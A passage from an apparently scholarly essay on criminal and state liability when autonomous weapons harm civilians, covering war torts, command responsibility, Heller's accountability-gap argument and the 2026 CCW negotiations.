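States met in Geneva in November 2026 to review the Convention on Conventional Weapons, the forum for most of these negotiations. Shortly before the meeting, Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) warned that failing to act would leave civilians dangerously exposed. Halfway through the conference, 98 states supported a binding agreement, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons*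 (2026) later reported that opposition from the United States and Russia had kept the conference from agreeing on a mandate to negotiate one.

### War torts

Crootof (2016), in *War Torts*, agrees that neither direct nor command responsibility fits an accident that nobody intended or recklessly risked. In one of the article's examples, an armed autonomous vessel patrolling for enemy warships sinks a cruise ship. Crootof does not regard this as a failure of criminal law, because criminal law exists to condemn guilty people and in this case there are none. A ban on autonomous weapons is unlikely to succeed, and it might do harm if the weapons turn out to spare more civilians than soldiers do.

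Crootof also rejects the most common solution, which is to make negligence a war crime. Criminal law prohibits conduct outright, whereas a negligence standard requires only as much care as is worth taking, which suits activities that society wants to continue. She argues that fatal accidents are so common in war that almost every commander would become a war criminal. Prosecutors would then either bring no cases or seem to choose them for political reasons. It would also be hard to justify criminalizing negligence with autonomous weapons but not equally deadly negligence with ordinary ones. The claim about almost every commander is exaggerated, because a law could cover only gross negligence, but the worry about selective prosecution is reasonable.

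Crootof's alternative borrows from tort law, the part of domestic law that makes people compensate those they wrongfully injure. A war tort would be a serious violation of the laws of war for which a state is responsible. The same act could be both a war tort and a war crime, so an officer who recklessly released an indiscriminate weapon in a city could go to prison while the state paid the victims.

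Crootof would have the state that fielded the weapon pay, rather than an individual, for practical reasons. The state decides what to buy and how to use it, can afford adequate compensation, and may be less likely to overuse such weapons if it expects to pay. Much of the necessary law already exists, since states must make full reparation for wrongful acts attributable to them, which can mean restoring what they damaged, paying compensation, or acknowledging the breach and apologising.

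Liability would be strict, so victims would not have to prove that anyone had been careless. They could hardly ever prove this with a complex weapon, because the mistake might lie in the design, the code, the manufacture or the decision to deploy. Strict liability would also give the state a reason to limit how often it uses the weapon. Under a negligence rule, a state that took reasonable care would owe nothing however many missions it flew, but under strict liability each additional mission would add to the damages it could expect to pay. The state's only defence would be to prove that the victim had knowingly assumed an unreasonable risk.

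Someone would also have to bring the claims, but victims often lack the means to sue a foreign state, and their own government may have political reasons not to. Crootof suggests independent officials, called International Representative Plaintiffs, who could bring cases on victims' behalf before a special tribunal. The International Court of Justice is a poor forum because it can hear a case only if the states involved consent, and in 2016 only 72 of the 193 UN members accepted its jurisdiction in general.

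The article's main precedent is the shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655 on 3 July 1988. The USS Vincennes, an American warship in the Strait of Hormuz, fired on the airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system had mislabelled the aircraft as an F-14 fighter, and the crew authorised the shot although other data suggested that the plane was no threat. Human Rights Watch notes that the victims' heirs could not sue in American courts because of the immunity for combat activities. Iran sued in the International Court of Justice, and in 1996 the United States agreed to pay the families $61.8 million without admitting fault. Crootof infers that states object less to paying than to accepting moral blame, and might welcome a category that separates the two.

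The precedent supports that inference, but it also shows that compensation depends heavily on who makes the claim. Between 2001 and the spring of 2007, according to figures Crootof cites, the United States paid about $32 million to civilians it had injured in Afghanistan and Iraq and to the families of those it had killed. That is roughly half what it paid for the airliner, where another state was pressing the claim.

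Strict liability removes the need to prove fault, but a war tort in the 2016 sense still requires a serious violation of the laws of war, so it does not cover accidents that break no rule. If the army tested the drone properly and took every feasible precaution, its lawyers could argue that the strike on the farm machinery was a lawful mistake and that the state owes nothing. Crootof (2022), in *War Torts*, a later article with the same main title, addresses the wider problem that no one is liable for lawful but unintended harm, however many civilians suffer it.

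Human Rights Watch's objection to no-fault payments applies here too. A commander who had filed away two reports about tractors would lose nothing when the treasury paid, unless the state disciplined that commander. Crootof would answer that war torts are meant to work alongside criminal law, and that a commander who acted recklessly should still face trial.

States would have to agree to all this. The United States and Russia, which would not accept even a mandate to negotiate in 2026, have no obvious reason to submit to a tribunal that could order them to pay. Crootof's best argument for agreeing is the prediction that people will demand that someone answer for the first massacre by a machine. If states cannot be held liable, courts may then stretch criminal law to cover an officer whose conduct was not a crime at the time.

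## The case that existing liability of human users is enough

War torts would make states pay for deaths for which no one can be criminally convicted. In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), Heller, an international lawyer who advises the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court on war crimes, doubts that such deaths are a new problem. He agrees with Spadaro that a machine cannot be a commander's subordinate. He also agrees that if nobody who programmed or operated a weapon had a guilty mind, there is no underlying crime and no superior to convict. But he points out that nobody can be convicted when soldiers kill civilians by honest mistake either.

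### The comparison with human error

In one of Heller's examples, a bombardier drops bombs on a military base and an unexpected wind carries some of them into a civilian area. In another, a soldier fires a missile at an ammunition depot with a few civilians nearby, and dozens more arrive while it is in the air. In a third, a soldier destroys a Red Cross ambulance after mistaking it for an enemy tank. None of the three has committed a war crime, because none acted with intent, knowledge or recklessness. Their commanders are not liable either. On Heller's account, an honest belief that the ambulance was a tank protects the soldier even if the belief was grossly negligent.

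Heller concludes that an "accountability gap", his term for the responsibility gap in criminal law, counts against autonomous weapons only if it is larger than the gap human soldiers already leave. The size of each gap depends on how often machines or soldiers make errors for which no one is criminally responsible.

That test measures the number of such errors, not their share of all wrongful deaths, and the two can move in opposite directions. Suppose soldiers would kill 100 civilians in a campaign, 40 on purpose and 60 by mistake, while machines would kill 50, all by mistake. Deaths with nobody to prosecute would fall from 60 to 50, but their share of the total would rise from 60 to 100 per cent. The machines do better on Heller's test, and civilians would presumably prefer them too. Anyone who agrees with Sparrow that a just war requires a responsible person for every death would still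 object to the machines, but would also have to object to the soldiers' 60 mistaken killings.

### When somebody is to blame

Heller also thinks that critics count too many cases as part of the gap. They worry, for example, about the "problem of many hands", in which programmers, operators, commanders, manufacturers and the officials who review new weapons can all blame one another. Heller replies that anyone who deliberately uses a weapon to commit a war crime will almost certainly leave a trace of the order or the programming in its system. Bo and colleagues agree that digital logs could help investigators, but warn that incidents are harder to reconstruct because AI is opaque. Logs are also better evidence of what people did than of what they knew. A log can show who set the target area, but not whether that person had heard that the software confused tractors with tanks.

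Heller argues that the more people take part, the more likely it is that one of them knew enough to be guilty, which reverses the problem of many hands. One guilty person is enough to close the responsibility gap. He imagines a weapon that mistakes police uniforms for military ones and kills a group of policemen. The officer who activated it did not know that it could not tell the uniforms apart, but the programmer who tested its object recognition did. Heller says that a court could convict the programmer of aiding and abetting a war crime.

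This conviction would be harder to obtain than he suggests. Someone who aids and abets normally helps another person commit a crime, but the officer in this example has committed none. The programmer also knew only that the weapon could make the mistake, not that it would. Still, the example shows that an investigation need not end because the operator is innocent.

A superior may still be liable even if investigators cannot identify the guilty person. Heller bases this on the Yugoslavia tribunal's case against Naser Orić, a Bosnian Muslim commander. In 2006 the trial judges held that prosecutors need not name the perpetrators if they can show that the perpetrators belonged to a unit or group under the superior's control. So a court could convict a commander without knowing which of the commander's operators committed the crime.

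Under the ruling, a court can convict a commander without naming the perpetrator, but it must still find that the perpetrator was guilty. The appeals judges acquitted Orić in 2008, partly because the trial judges had not decided whether his subordinate was criminally responsible. Unlike the shooting of bound prisoners, a drone strike on farm machinery is not evidence that anyone meant to kill civilians.

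Heller extends the argument to civilians. If the guilty person must have been a programmer at a defence contractor, prosecutors could charge the company officials who had effective control over the programmers. Prosecutors would have to meet the stricter knowledge test for civilian superiors, which Heller equates with recklessness.

Heller admits one narrow gap that is specific to autonomous weapons. It arises when a human is responsible for the crime, nobody can identify that person, and the group they belong to is outside any military or civilian chain of command. He expects this to happen very rarely.

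At least one more such gap exists. Suppose the evidence shows that either a contractor's programmer or an army operator knowingly let the weapon attack civilians, but doesn't show which one did. Each belongs to a chain of command, so the case falls outside Heller's exception. Yet a court could not convict either person's superior, because it could not say whose subordinate committed the crime. When a soldier uses a rifle, the suspects seldom include both army personnel and a private company's employees.

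### The weapon as a tool

Michael Schmitt, then head of the international law department at the US Naval War College, made a simpler version of the argument ten years earlier. He wrote *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2013) in reply to Human Rights Watch's first call for a ban. Schmitt argued that a human can be responsible for an attack even when no human takes part in it. In his view, whoever programs a weapon to commit war crimes is accountable for them, and so is any commander or civilian supervisor of that person who knew or should have known about the programming and did nothing.

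Schmitt thought another case much more likely, in which an operator takes a weapon that cannot distinguish civilians from combatants and uses it where the two are mixed. The operator has committed the war crime of indiscriminate attack, and so has any commander who ordered it. A commander who knew the operation was about to begin and did not stop it is also liable.

This is the most useful of Schmitt's examples because it doesn't require anyone to intend civilian deaths. But the law behind it is less settled than Schmitt implies. Bo and colleagues point out that neither the First Additional Protocol nor the Rome Statute defines a specific war crime of indiscriminate attack for violations of the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants. Courts and scholars have constructed one from attacks that have no specific military target, use a weapon that cannot be aimed at one, or omit the necessary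 precautions. States also haven't agreed how often a weapon must be wrong before it counts as indiscriminate. Real operators are more likely to have a weapon that can usually distinguish civilians from combatants than one that cannot do so at all, like the one in Schmitt's example.

Some philosophers reach a similar view by asking what kind of thing an autonomous weapon is. Schieman, in *The Soldier's Share*, calls it a tool, though "a rather sophisticated one", and looks for responsibility in the decision to delegate a task to it. The precedent is Captor, a mine that the US Navy introduced in the late 1970s, which lay under water until it detected a submarine and then launched a torpedo that homed in on the sound. The Navy said that Captor could tell Soviet attack submarines from other traffic, but like every such system it made some errors. Commanders managed that risk by choosing when,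 where and how to lay the mines. Schieman thinks that commanders of autonomous weapons have the same duty to use them only where and when they can be expected to behave acceptably.

This account explains why a commander is answerable without calling the machine a subordinate, but it does not show that existing criminal law covers everyone who is answerable. Schieman would blame commanders for negligence and even incompetence, and Heller himself says neither is enough for a war crime.

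### Intent, knowledge and recklessness

How much existing law covers depends largely on the required state of mind. Heller generally writes as if recklessness were enough for a war crime, but he concedes in a footnote that the Rome Statute requires intent and knowledge, except in its rule on command responsibility. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) explains that the International Criminal Court kept to this reading in the case of Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader, and declined to extend liability to people who foresee a possible harm and accept it. Lawyers call this state of mind *dolus eventualis*, and it is close to recklessness.

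Suppose the commander of the drone believed there was a one-in-twenty chance that it would attack farm machinery, and sent it out anyway. This could be a war crime on the ICRC's reading of the First Additional Protocol, but it is not one on the strict reading of the Rome Statute, because the commander neither wanted the resulting deaths nor thought them virtually certain.

The strict reading also protects reckless soldiers, so it does not by itself refute Heller's comparison. But it probably matters more for machines. A soldier under fire who misidentifies a vehicle often has no warning of the mistake, whereas people who develop and deploy software usually know from test results roughly how often it fails. Their typical fault is accepting a known risk, which the strict reading leaves unpunished.

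Even if recklessness were enough for guilt, many cases would still be left out. Marta Bo's *Autonomous Weapons and the Responsibility Gap in light of the Mens Rea* (2021) examines indiscriminate attacks in which people work with semi-autonomous weapons or rely on AI to choose targets, and concludes that even *dolus eventualis* would be missing in most of them. Bo was also the lead author of the Stockholm institute's report. The Asser Institute's summary of the article, *New publication*, explains that automation changes the conditions in which people think and decide. An operator who has watched a system choose correctly hundreds of times may not consider that it could be wrong this time. Recklessness requires awareness of the risk, so it would not cover that operator, though it would cover a commander who had considered the one-in-twenty chance.

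#### Failing to stop an attack

Another *New publication* notice from the Asser Institute describes Bo's example of a weapon programmed to attack military targets, such as a tank, that instead attacks a bus full of civilians. This case is harder for Heller if, after launch, the operator sees the bus on a screen, has time to abort, and does nothing.

A soldier who recognised the bus and fired would plainly be guilty. The operator knew as much but only failed to act, and it is uncertain whether that omission is a war crime. Opinio Juris' *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) explains that a person can ostensibly commit a crime by omission only if the law defines the crime by its result. The First Additional Protocol defines the crime this way, because it requires death or serious injury. The Rome Statute instead defines it by conduct, as directing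 an attack at civilians. Bo and colleagues add that the statute's drafters rejected a general rule on omissions because they could not agree on its terms.

Command responsibility would fill this gap if the attacker were human, since a superior who watches a subordinate open fire on a bus must intervene. When the attacker is a machine, there is no subordinate, so the person who could abort the attack may escape both kinds of liability. Soldiers' honest mistakes create no equivalent gap, and this one is much less far-fetched than the gap Heller admits.

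### One flaw in many weapons

Even if machines and soldiers made mistakes equally often, the machines' mistakes could be much more likely to happen together. One gunner may mistake a tractor for a tank while the gunner in the next vehicle does not, but drones that run the same software will tend to make the same mistake in the same conditions.

Suppose soldiers and drones each carry out 1,000 attacks and wrongly hit civilians in ten of them. The soldiers' errors have different causes and are scattered over a year. The drones' errors all happen in the first week of the harvest, when unfamiliar machinery appears on the roads, and before anyone has investigated the first error. The error rates are equal, but the drones have caused a massacre for which, on Heller's account, nobody is criminally responsible.

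The same uniformity makes the flaw easier to correct. Engineers can repair every drone with one update, much faster than an army could retrain every gunner. Once a failure is reported, commanders who use the software and receive the report are also on notice. Shared flaws therefore do not prove that machines are worse, but they show that a fair comparison needs more than an average error rate. It would also count how many people a flaw can kill before someone is in a position to stop it.

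### Whether equal gaps excuse each other

Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, accepts that the law already leaves many mistakes in war unpunished but argues that this is not inevitable. War crimes law focuses on intended harm, and governments have shown little will to pursue unintended harm. Responsibility for an air strike is already so divided among analysts and commanders that each can blame the information the others provided. Bo fears that AI will add more layers to this process, and wants courts and states to rethink the rules for both human and machine errors.

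Heller and Bo can both be right, because they are answering different questions. Heller asks whether the gap is a reason to ban one kind of weapon, and it is not if other weapons leave an equal gap. Bo asks whether the law should accept the gap at all, and the fact that it has existed for a long time does not make it acceptable. If the law should punish a commander who carelessly sends out a faulty drone, it should probably also punish one who carelessly sends out an exhausted and badly briefed gun crew.

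Heller's own article, however, gives a reason to treat the two gaps differently. Heller argues that soldiers err because they decide in seconds, frightened and short of sleep, while those who program and activate autonomous weapons decide beforehand, with time to deliberate and to check whether a weapon has been reliable. Heller presents this as an advantage of the machines, but people who have time to check also have less excuse for not checking. A gunner's split-second error is much easier to forgive than a planner's careless approval, even though the law may treat them alike because neither involves intent.

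### What data would settle the comparison

To apply Heller's test, investigators would need to know how often attacks by soldiers and by machines wrongly hit civilians in similar fighting and against similar targets. They would have to separate innocent errors from reckless and deliberate ones because, where recklessness is a crime, only innocent errors fall into the accountability gap. They would also need to record how much errors cluster.

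The figures that Heller cites fall well short of this. One estimate attributes 70 per cent of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq to misidentification, and another attributes half of civilian casualties in Afghanistan to it. These are shares of casualties, not the proportion of attacks that went wrong, so they are not comparable with a machine's error rate.

Heller also draws on experiments. In one, American military cadets had to decide quickly whether men in photographs were holding guns or harmless objects. They mistook tools for weapons more often after seeing the faces of Middle Eastern men in traditional dress. In another, naval officers judged the threat from approaching aircraft in six 18-minute simulations. They gave too much weight to evidence that supported their final conclusions, and experienced officers were as biased as trainees. These studies are good evidence that people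 make predictable mistakes, but they do not measure how often soldiers make them in battle.

Bo objects that statistics on human targeting errors are lacking, and that a machine's accuracy in tests may not predict its accuracy in new conditions. She also doubts that human and machine errors can be separated. Users of Lavender, an Israeli system that proposes people as targets, still approved each strike, but one told +972 Magazine that each approval took about 20 seconds. In the Vincennes disaster, the combat system's label was wrong, but according to Heller the crew also ignored its correct information that the airliner was climbing. It would be arbitrary to attribute the deaths to human error alone or machine error alone.

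Heller (2025) argues in *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* that laboratory studies and records of soldiers' shooting accuracy are imperfect but usable. He calls the superiority of machines a prediction that could prove wrong. He expects it to come true sooner in the air and at sea than in crowded cities, and perhaps never in close urban fighting. Schwarz and Renic (2025) argue in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* that comparing humans with machines is unproductive. Heller answers that anyone who rejects the comparison outright must be willing to reject machines even if they would kill fewer civilians.

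Heller's comparison is a strong answer to critics who refuse to compare machines with soldiers, but a weaker one to critics who want data. In 2023 Heller required critics to show that machines would widen the accountability gap. In 2025 he wrote that a state wanting to use an autonomous weapon must show that the weapon obeys the laws of war at least as well as soldiers would in the same situation. The later rule is better because the state controls the test results and strike records. If it applies to accountability too, a state that has not collected the data or will not disclose it cannot rely on Heller's comparison.

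## Proposals to keep the superior's duties and change the offence

The commander in the drone case filed away two reports about tractors and sent the drone out again. On Heller's and Spadaro's accounts, the commander can be convicted only if a prosecutor proves intent or, where the law allows it, recklessness. Several lawyers respond by separating the superior's duties from the criminal rule that enforces them. The duties make sense for an officer in charge of autonomous weapons even if the criminal rule does not fit. The proposals differ on what should happen to a superior who neglects these duties and on how much of the law would have to change.

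### Duties that need no new law

Spadaro denies that a weapon can be a subordinate, but still uses the doctrine to work out a superior's duties when human subordinates operate one. Training must cover the laws of war and also how the system works, how it may malfunction and how to switch it off. The commander must understand the technology well enough to judge whether its use is lawful in the circumstances. No treaty expressly requires commanders to understand their weapons, but Spadaro derives the duty from the First Additional Protocol's rule that armed forces take constant care to spare civilians.

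Before a mission, the commander can decide how much automation the mission needs and tell operators where and for how long they may use the weapon. Afterwards, the commander needs reports on what the weapon did so that engineers can reprogram it if necessary. A commander who learns of a serious fault may have to take the whole system out of use until engineers have reprogrammed it.

This would require no change in the law, because Spadaro is describing what the existing duty to prevent crimes already requires. Liability for breaching that duty would also stay the same. After a first malfunction, the superior and the operator are both on notice. If a subordinate then commits a war crime with the faulty weapon, and has the required state of mind, the superior is liable for failing to prevent it.

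That rule works badly when a commander fails to pass on a warning, because the failure leaves the commander in a better legal position, at least under this doctrine. The commander here kept the two reports in a drawer, so the operator who launched the drone is innocent and there is no subordinate's crime for the commander to answer for. If the commander had passed on the reports and the operator had launched anyway, the operator might be guilty of a reckless attack, at least where recklessness is enough, and the commander would then be liable as the superior.

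Spadaro distinguishes these duties from the duty to take precautions in attack, although the two often require the same conduct, such as choosing the weapon that endangers fewer civilians.

### Building the duties into the weapon

Matthew Miller, a US Army lawyer, turns the same duties into requirements for the weapon's design. He defines "meaningful human control", a phrase that the American delegation has criticised as ambiguous, as the control a commander needs to exercise responsible command. Commanders of human troops do not supervise each pull of a trigger, so on this definition a person need not approve each shot. The design must instead allow commanders to do three things:

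- understand what the weapon can and cannot do, and explain this to their forces;
- limit at least the time and the area in which it operates;
- investigate why it did something unexpected.

Miller illustrates the limits with an imaginary weapon that hunts tanks. In tests, it misidentifies targets slightly more often than a person would. Enemy tanks are moving along main roads that pass through towns. The commander could confine the weapon to stretches of road far from the towns, use it when there is little traffic, and set up roadblocks to keep civilians out. Attack helicopters could support the infantry in the towns, where human pilots are better at telling fighters from civilians.

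Closer to the towns, the commander would need further controls, such as zones around hospitals and religious buildings where the weapon may not fire. If these were not enough, a person would have to approve targets or watch the weapon and be able to stop it. An enemy may jam the connection, so the commander must also be able to decide beforehand whether the weapon will keep attacking or stop when it loses contact.

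The requirement to investigate is the most demanding. Miller expects that a high level of command would usually have to run the inquiry, because only that level would have the necessary experts. The investigators would ask whether the commanders concerned had set proper limits. If headquarters had overstated the weapon's reliability, the higher commander might face discipline for training subordinates badly. If the lower commander should have known better, that commander could be liable instead. But investigators may be unable to establish why an AI system acted as it did. Miller concludes that commanders would then have to restrict the weapon severely or stop using it.

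A state could adopt all this as a purchasing rule without waiting for a treaty. Miller is less convincing on punishment, because he thinks existing command responsibility already covers a commander who fails to investigate. He compares an autonomous weapon's first unforeseeable error to a satellite-guided bomb that strays and hits a civilian building. In his view, a commander who does not investigate the error and keeps using the bombs where they may fail again could be criminally liable.

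Miller himself says, though, that the first stray bomb probably violates no law, so there is no crime to punish. If a second bomb strays, the pilot who trusted the guidance system has no guilty mind. The commander has plainly done something wrong, but command responsibility requires an underlying crime, and there still isn't one. The duties Miller describes are sound, but the penalty he attaches to them would often require new law.

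### Changing what superiors answer for

Peter Margulies and Neha Jain accept that the law would have to change, whereas Buchan and Tsagourias read Article 28 of the Rome Statute as already covering machines. Spadaro classes Margulies and Jain separately, as proposing new versions of the doctrine of command responsibility that would allow for some forms of machine criminality.

*Making Autonomous Weapons Accountable*, a 2017 book chapter by Margulies, would require commanders to exercise continuing diligence over what a weapon learns and how it performs, checking it for as long as it is in service. Testing before deployment cannot be enough for a weapon that goes on learning, because its behaviour may change after it passes the tests. A commander who did not keep checking could be convicted as a superior for what the weapon did.

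In a 2016 chapter, Jain looks for new frameworks of individual responsibility. Spadaro reads it as another proposal to adapt superior responsibility so that a machine's conduct could take the place of a soldier's crime. The superior would still have to prevent the harm and would still face a criminal conviction for failing to do so.

Spadaro lists three ways to make such a change: an amendment to the Rome Statute, a new treaty, and changes in army manuals and military penal codes that might eventually alter customary law. The last route is slow, but a few willing states could start on it alone.

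#### Officials who approve weapons

In *AI Enabled Weapons*, Jenks and Roff argue that the standard of knowledge also has to change. "Should have known" depends on commanders being able to follow their subordinates' actions closely enough to notice signs of a coming violation. Jenks and Roff think this becomes impossible when AI systems carry out many tasks across a battlefield. They would ask instead whether the commander behaved reasonably.

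Judging whether a commander acted reasonably requires a standard of comparison. Armed forces would have to teach officers how to operate a system and in which circumstances and environments, and at what level of risk, they may use it. The training would have to be widespread enough for other commanders to judge a colleague's conduct. When a weapon is new, few officers will have the experience to do so.

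Jenks and Roff also propose what they call acquisition accountability. The officials who review a new weapon and confirm that it complies with the law would be accountable for how carefully they did this. If the weapon later caused objectively foreseeable violations, those officials could face criminal liability instead of the commander.

The proposal changes less for commanders than it seems to, because on the 2009 reading of Article 28, a commander who exercised due diligence and still learned nothing already has a defence. What is new is the liability of officials, whom Buchan and Tsagourias leave out. Including officials is reasonable, because they see the test results and can refuse to approve a weapon. But making the official liable instead of the commander is too simple. If the reviewers had warned that the drone confused tractors with armoured vehicles, and the commander had ignored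 the warning, the fault would be mostly the commander's. The proposal also needs a new offence, because international criminal law does not punish anyone for carelessly approving a weapon.

#### Penalties short of a conviction

In a 2021 article, James Kraska replaces command responsibility with the broader idea of command accountability. According to Spadaro, Kraska means this to reflect how armed forces work, and it includes administrative and non-judicial measures as well as criminal responsibility. The superior's duties stay much the same, but an officer who breaches them might be reprimanded or removed from command instead of imprisoned.

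Armies can already relieve an officer of command for losing control of a unit, so little law would have to change. They do not have to prove that anyone committed a crime, so they can act even if the operator is innocent and the machine cannot form intent. They can also act after a near miss, before a drone has killed anybody.

Kraska's approach is a good way to correct commanders, but it does little to show victims that someone has answered for a death, because the army judges its own officers, often in private. A family that lost someone on the road might never learn that the commander had received a reprimand, or for what. An army that wants to keep using a weapon also has a reason to treat the weapon's failures as nobody's fault.

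### What states have accepted

States have accepted many of these duties in principle, but almost always as duties of states. The main forum is the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), which meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Its 2019 guiding principles tie accountability to a responsible chain of human command and control. Spadaro notes that the group also warned against anthropomorphising the weapons, which counts against treating them as subordinates. In later submissions, France and Germany, Chile and Mexico, and China supported keeping the weapons within a human chain of command.

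The GGE on LAWS drafted elements for a possible agreement from 2024 to 2026. Its *Rolling text* (2025), a draft dated 18 December, includes versions of all three of Miller's requirements. Under the draft, states would test the weapons in realistic conditions and train those in the chain of command. They would limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks a weapon may carry out by itself. They would also have effective internal procedures to investigate and report incidents that may involve violations.

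This draft says states "must" ensure individual accountability, investigate incidents, and take steps to prevent and suppress violations, but only "should" provide training, understandable controls, and limits on time and area. Miller, however, considers such limits the minimum for lawful use. The draft also says states should prevent a weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through learning in real time. That would rule out some of the learning that Margulies wants commanders to supervise.

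The draft adds nothing to existing law on individual guilt. People remain accountable "in accordance with applicable international law", so a prosecutor would still lack an underlying crime.

#### The report of September 2026

By July 2026 the draft had become more specific. According to the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), it required a weapon's operation to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Miller's investigators would need systems that are traceable and explainable. The ICRC called the draft a strong basis for a treaty, but regretted that it did not prohibit weapons aimed at people. It also objected that negotiators had removed a rule limiting the weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. That rule would have excluded targets such as a bus, which may carry soldiers in the morning and civilians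 in the afternoon. Even so, it would not have protected the people on the farm machinery, because the drone was searching for armoured vehicles and misidentified the machinery.

During the final session, Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to keep the paragraph on human control. It said the paragraph's main elements were a responsible chain of command, limits on operations, a guarantee that only a human can change targets and mission parameters, and the ability to deactivate the weapon.

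The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. The group's chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, told a preparatory meeting the following week that the report includes a requirement for human judgment and control, and measures on responsibility and accountability, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. At the same meeting, Austria complained that a few delegations had made last-minute changes and that important paragraphs had disappeared. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) found that the text fell short of the progress behind it but was sufficient to start negotiations.

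The report describes an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by a human operator. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains that earlier drafts required the components to be functionally integrated. Under the new wording, a sensor, a separate analysis program and a missile battery could together count as one weapon, and the combination might change from one attack to the next. A responsible chain of command presupposes that someone is in charge of the whole weapon, but the sensor may belong to one unit, the missiles to another, and the program to a headquarters far from both. This makes it harder to say who the responsible commander is.

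The report also does little about the people Jenks and Roff want to reach. Horan, Ellison and Spangenberg (2026), in *Human Responsibility and Accountability*, find that the report places few direct obligations on the companies that develop these systems. They recommend continuous legal review of weapons that undergo material changes. This would ask of reviewers something like the continuing diligence that Margulies asks of commanders.

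#### The Review Conference

Løvold (2026) recounts in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that a clear majority at the November 2026 conference at first backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. The convention works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. At about two in the morning on the last day, the draft decision was still to "negotiate" an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected, and by half past three the draft used "elaborate" instead and omitted the prohibitions and restrictions. Løvold favours a treaty and calls the result non-committal.

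Jurist reports that the experts have 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument. States will decide only afterwards whether it will be legally binding. The United States had preferred voluntary norms, and Russia maintained that existing law covers the weapons. The Swiss presidency of the conference called the compromise a significant step forward.

Even a binding protocol would probably not have created a new crime for commanders. The drafts oblige states to ensure accountability, and each state would have to decide whether that required new criminal law.

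#### The American directive

The best-known national rule is US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Miller points out that the test is therefore human judgment rather than direct control over every action. The 2012 text also required realistic testing and training, and barred semi-autonomous weapons from selecting new targets if they lost contact with their operators.

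The department updated the directive in 2023. *Frameworks / Treaties*, an online guide to rules on AI weapons, says the new version keeps the standard of human judgment and requires senior officials to review systems that approach autonomous lethal use. This review resembles the due diligence that Jenks and Roff describe, but it carries no criminal liability. The directive binds the department as internal policy, and it can be rewritten by the department without other states' consent.

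| Text | Does it make a superior criminally liable? |
|---|---|
| Rome Statute, Article 28 | Yes, if people under the superior's control commit a crime. |
| First Additional Protocol, Articles 86 and 87 | Not by itself. It sets out duties, and states must repress grave breaches through their own law. |
| Guiding principles of 2019 | No. They are political commitments. |
| Expert group's report of September 2026 | No. It lists elements for an instrument that does not yet exist. |
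| Review Conference decision of November 2026 | No. It only tells the experts to go on drafting. |
| US Directive 3000.09 | No. An officer who disregards it may face discipline under US military law. |

### A lesser offence with a lesser penalty

States therefore agree fairly widely on what superiors should do, but no agreed text punishes a superior for failing to do it when no human subordinate is guilty. A new offence could cover such failures. The main objection, which Spadaro shares, is that it would punish superiors who are not sufficiently at fault and widen the gap between what superiors have done and what courts convict them of. Yamashita's lawyers made a similar complaint when they asked for clemency.

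Supporters of a new offence can answer that a court could convict the careless commander of failing to supervise a weapon rather than of attacking civilians. This would be a separate offence with its own name and a much lower maximum sentence.

Germany already does something like this for human subordinates. Under its Code of Crimes against International Law, passed in 2002, a commander who knowingly lets a subordinate commit a crime faces the same punishment as the subordinate. A commander who merely fails to supervise properly commits a different offence, punishable by up to five years in prison if the failure was intentional and up to three if it was negligent.

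As it stands, the German offence would not cover the drone, because it still requires a crime by a subordinate. A legislature would have to replace that requirement with one that does not depend on anyone's state of mind, such as an attack that kills or injures civilians who were not a lawful target. The prosecution would then have to prove that the commander could have prevented the attack and neglected a specific duty, such as acting on reports of earlier errors. The commander who filed away the two reports could be convicted, but one who had tested the software, asked for reports and received no warning would be acquitted regardless of the number of deaths.

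The offence could also cover all weapons, which would address Crootof's objection to singling out autonomous ones. Limiting it to gross negligence would avoid making almost every commander a criminal.

National courts would have to try most of these cases, because the Rome Statute limits the International Criminal Court to the most serious crimes. This is partly an advantage, since a parliament can create the offence without waiting for Russia and the United States to agree to a treaty. But a state would then be prosecuting its own officers, sometimes on evidence that its armed forces would rather keep secret, and a state that opposes binding international rules may not want similar rules in its own law.

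A lower sentence addresses the complaint that the punishment is out of proportion to the fault. People who think carelessness should never lead to prison would still object, and they believe the law should go no further than Kraska's reprimands and dismissals.

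## What a superior can be expected to know about an opaque system

The commander who had two reports about tractors on file had a warning that anyone could understand, but few real cases will be so easy. To convict someone of failing to supervise a weapon, a court would have to decide what a careful commander could have found out. The same question arises if the machine counts as a subordinate, as Buchan and Tsagourias hold, and in a different form if its users answer for it directly, as Heller holds. The question is hard because much of this software runs on neural networks, and even the engineers who train them often cannot say why the software picked one target over another.

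A commander might know how the system works internally, or might know how often it fails and in what conditions but not why, or might know that it is about to attack particular civilians.

Nobody expects officers to know how a soldier's mind works. Courts sometimes ask what a superior knew about a subordinate's purpose, as in cases of torture and genocide, but they infer that purpose from outward circumstances. Actual knowledge means knowing that the troops are committing the crime or are about to. Notice requires less, often only knowing that certain soldiers are likely to commit crimes. The warning signs mentioned in the Čelebići appeal, such as drinking before a mission, indicate a risk but not who will commit which crime.

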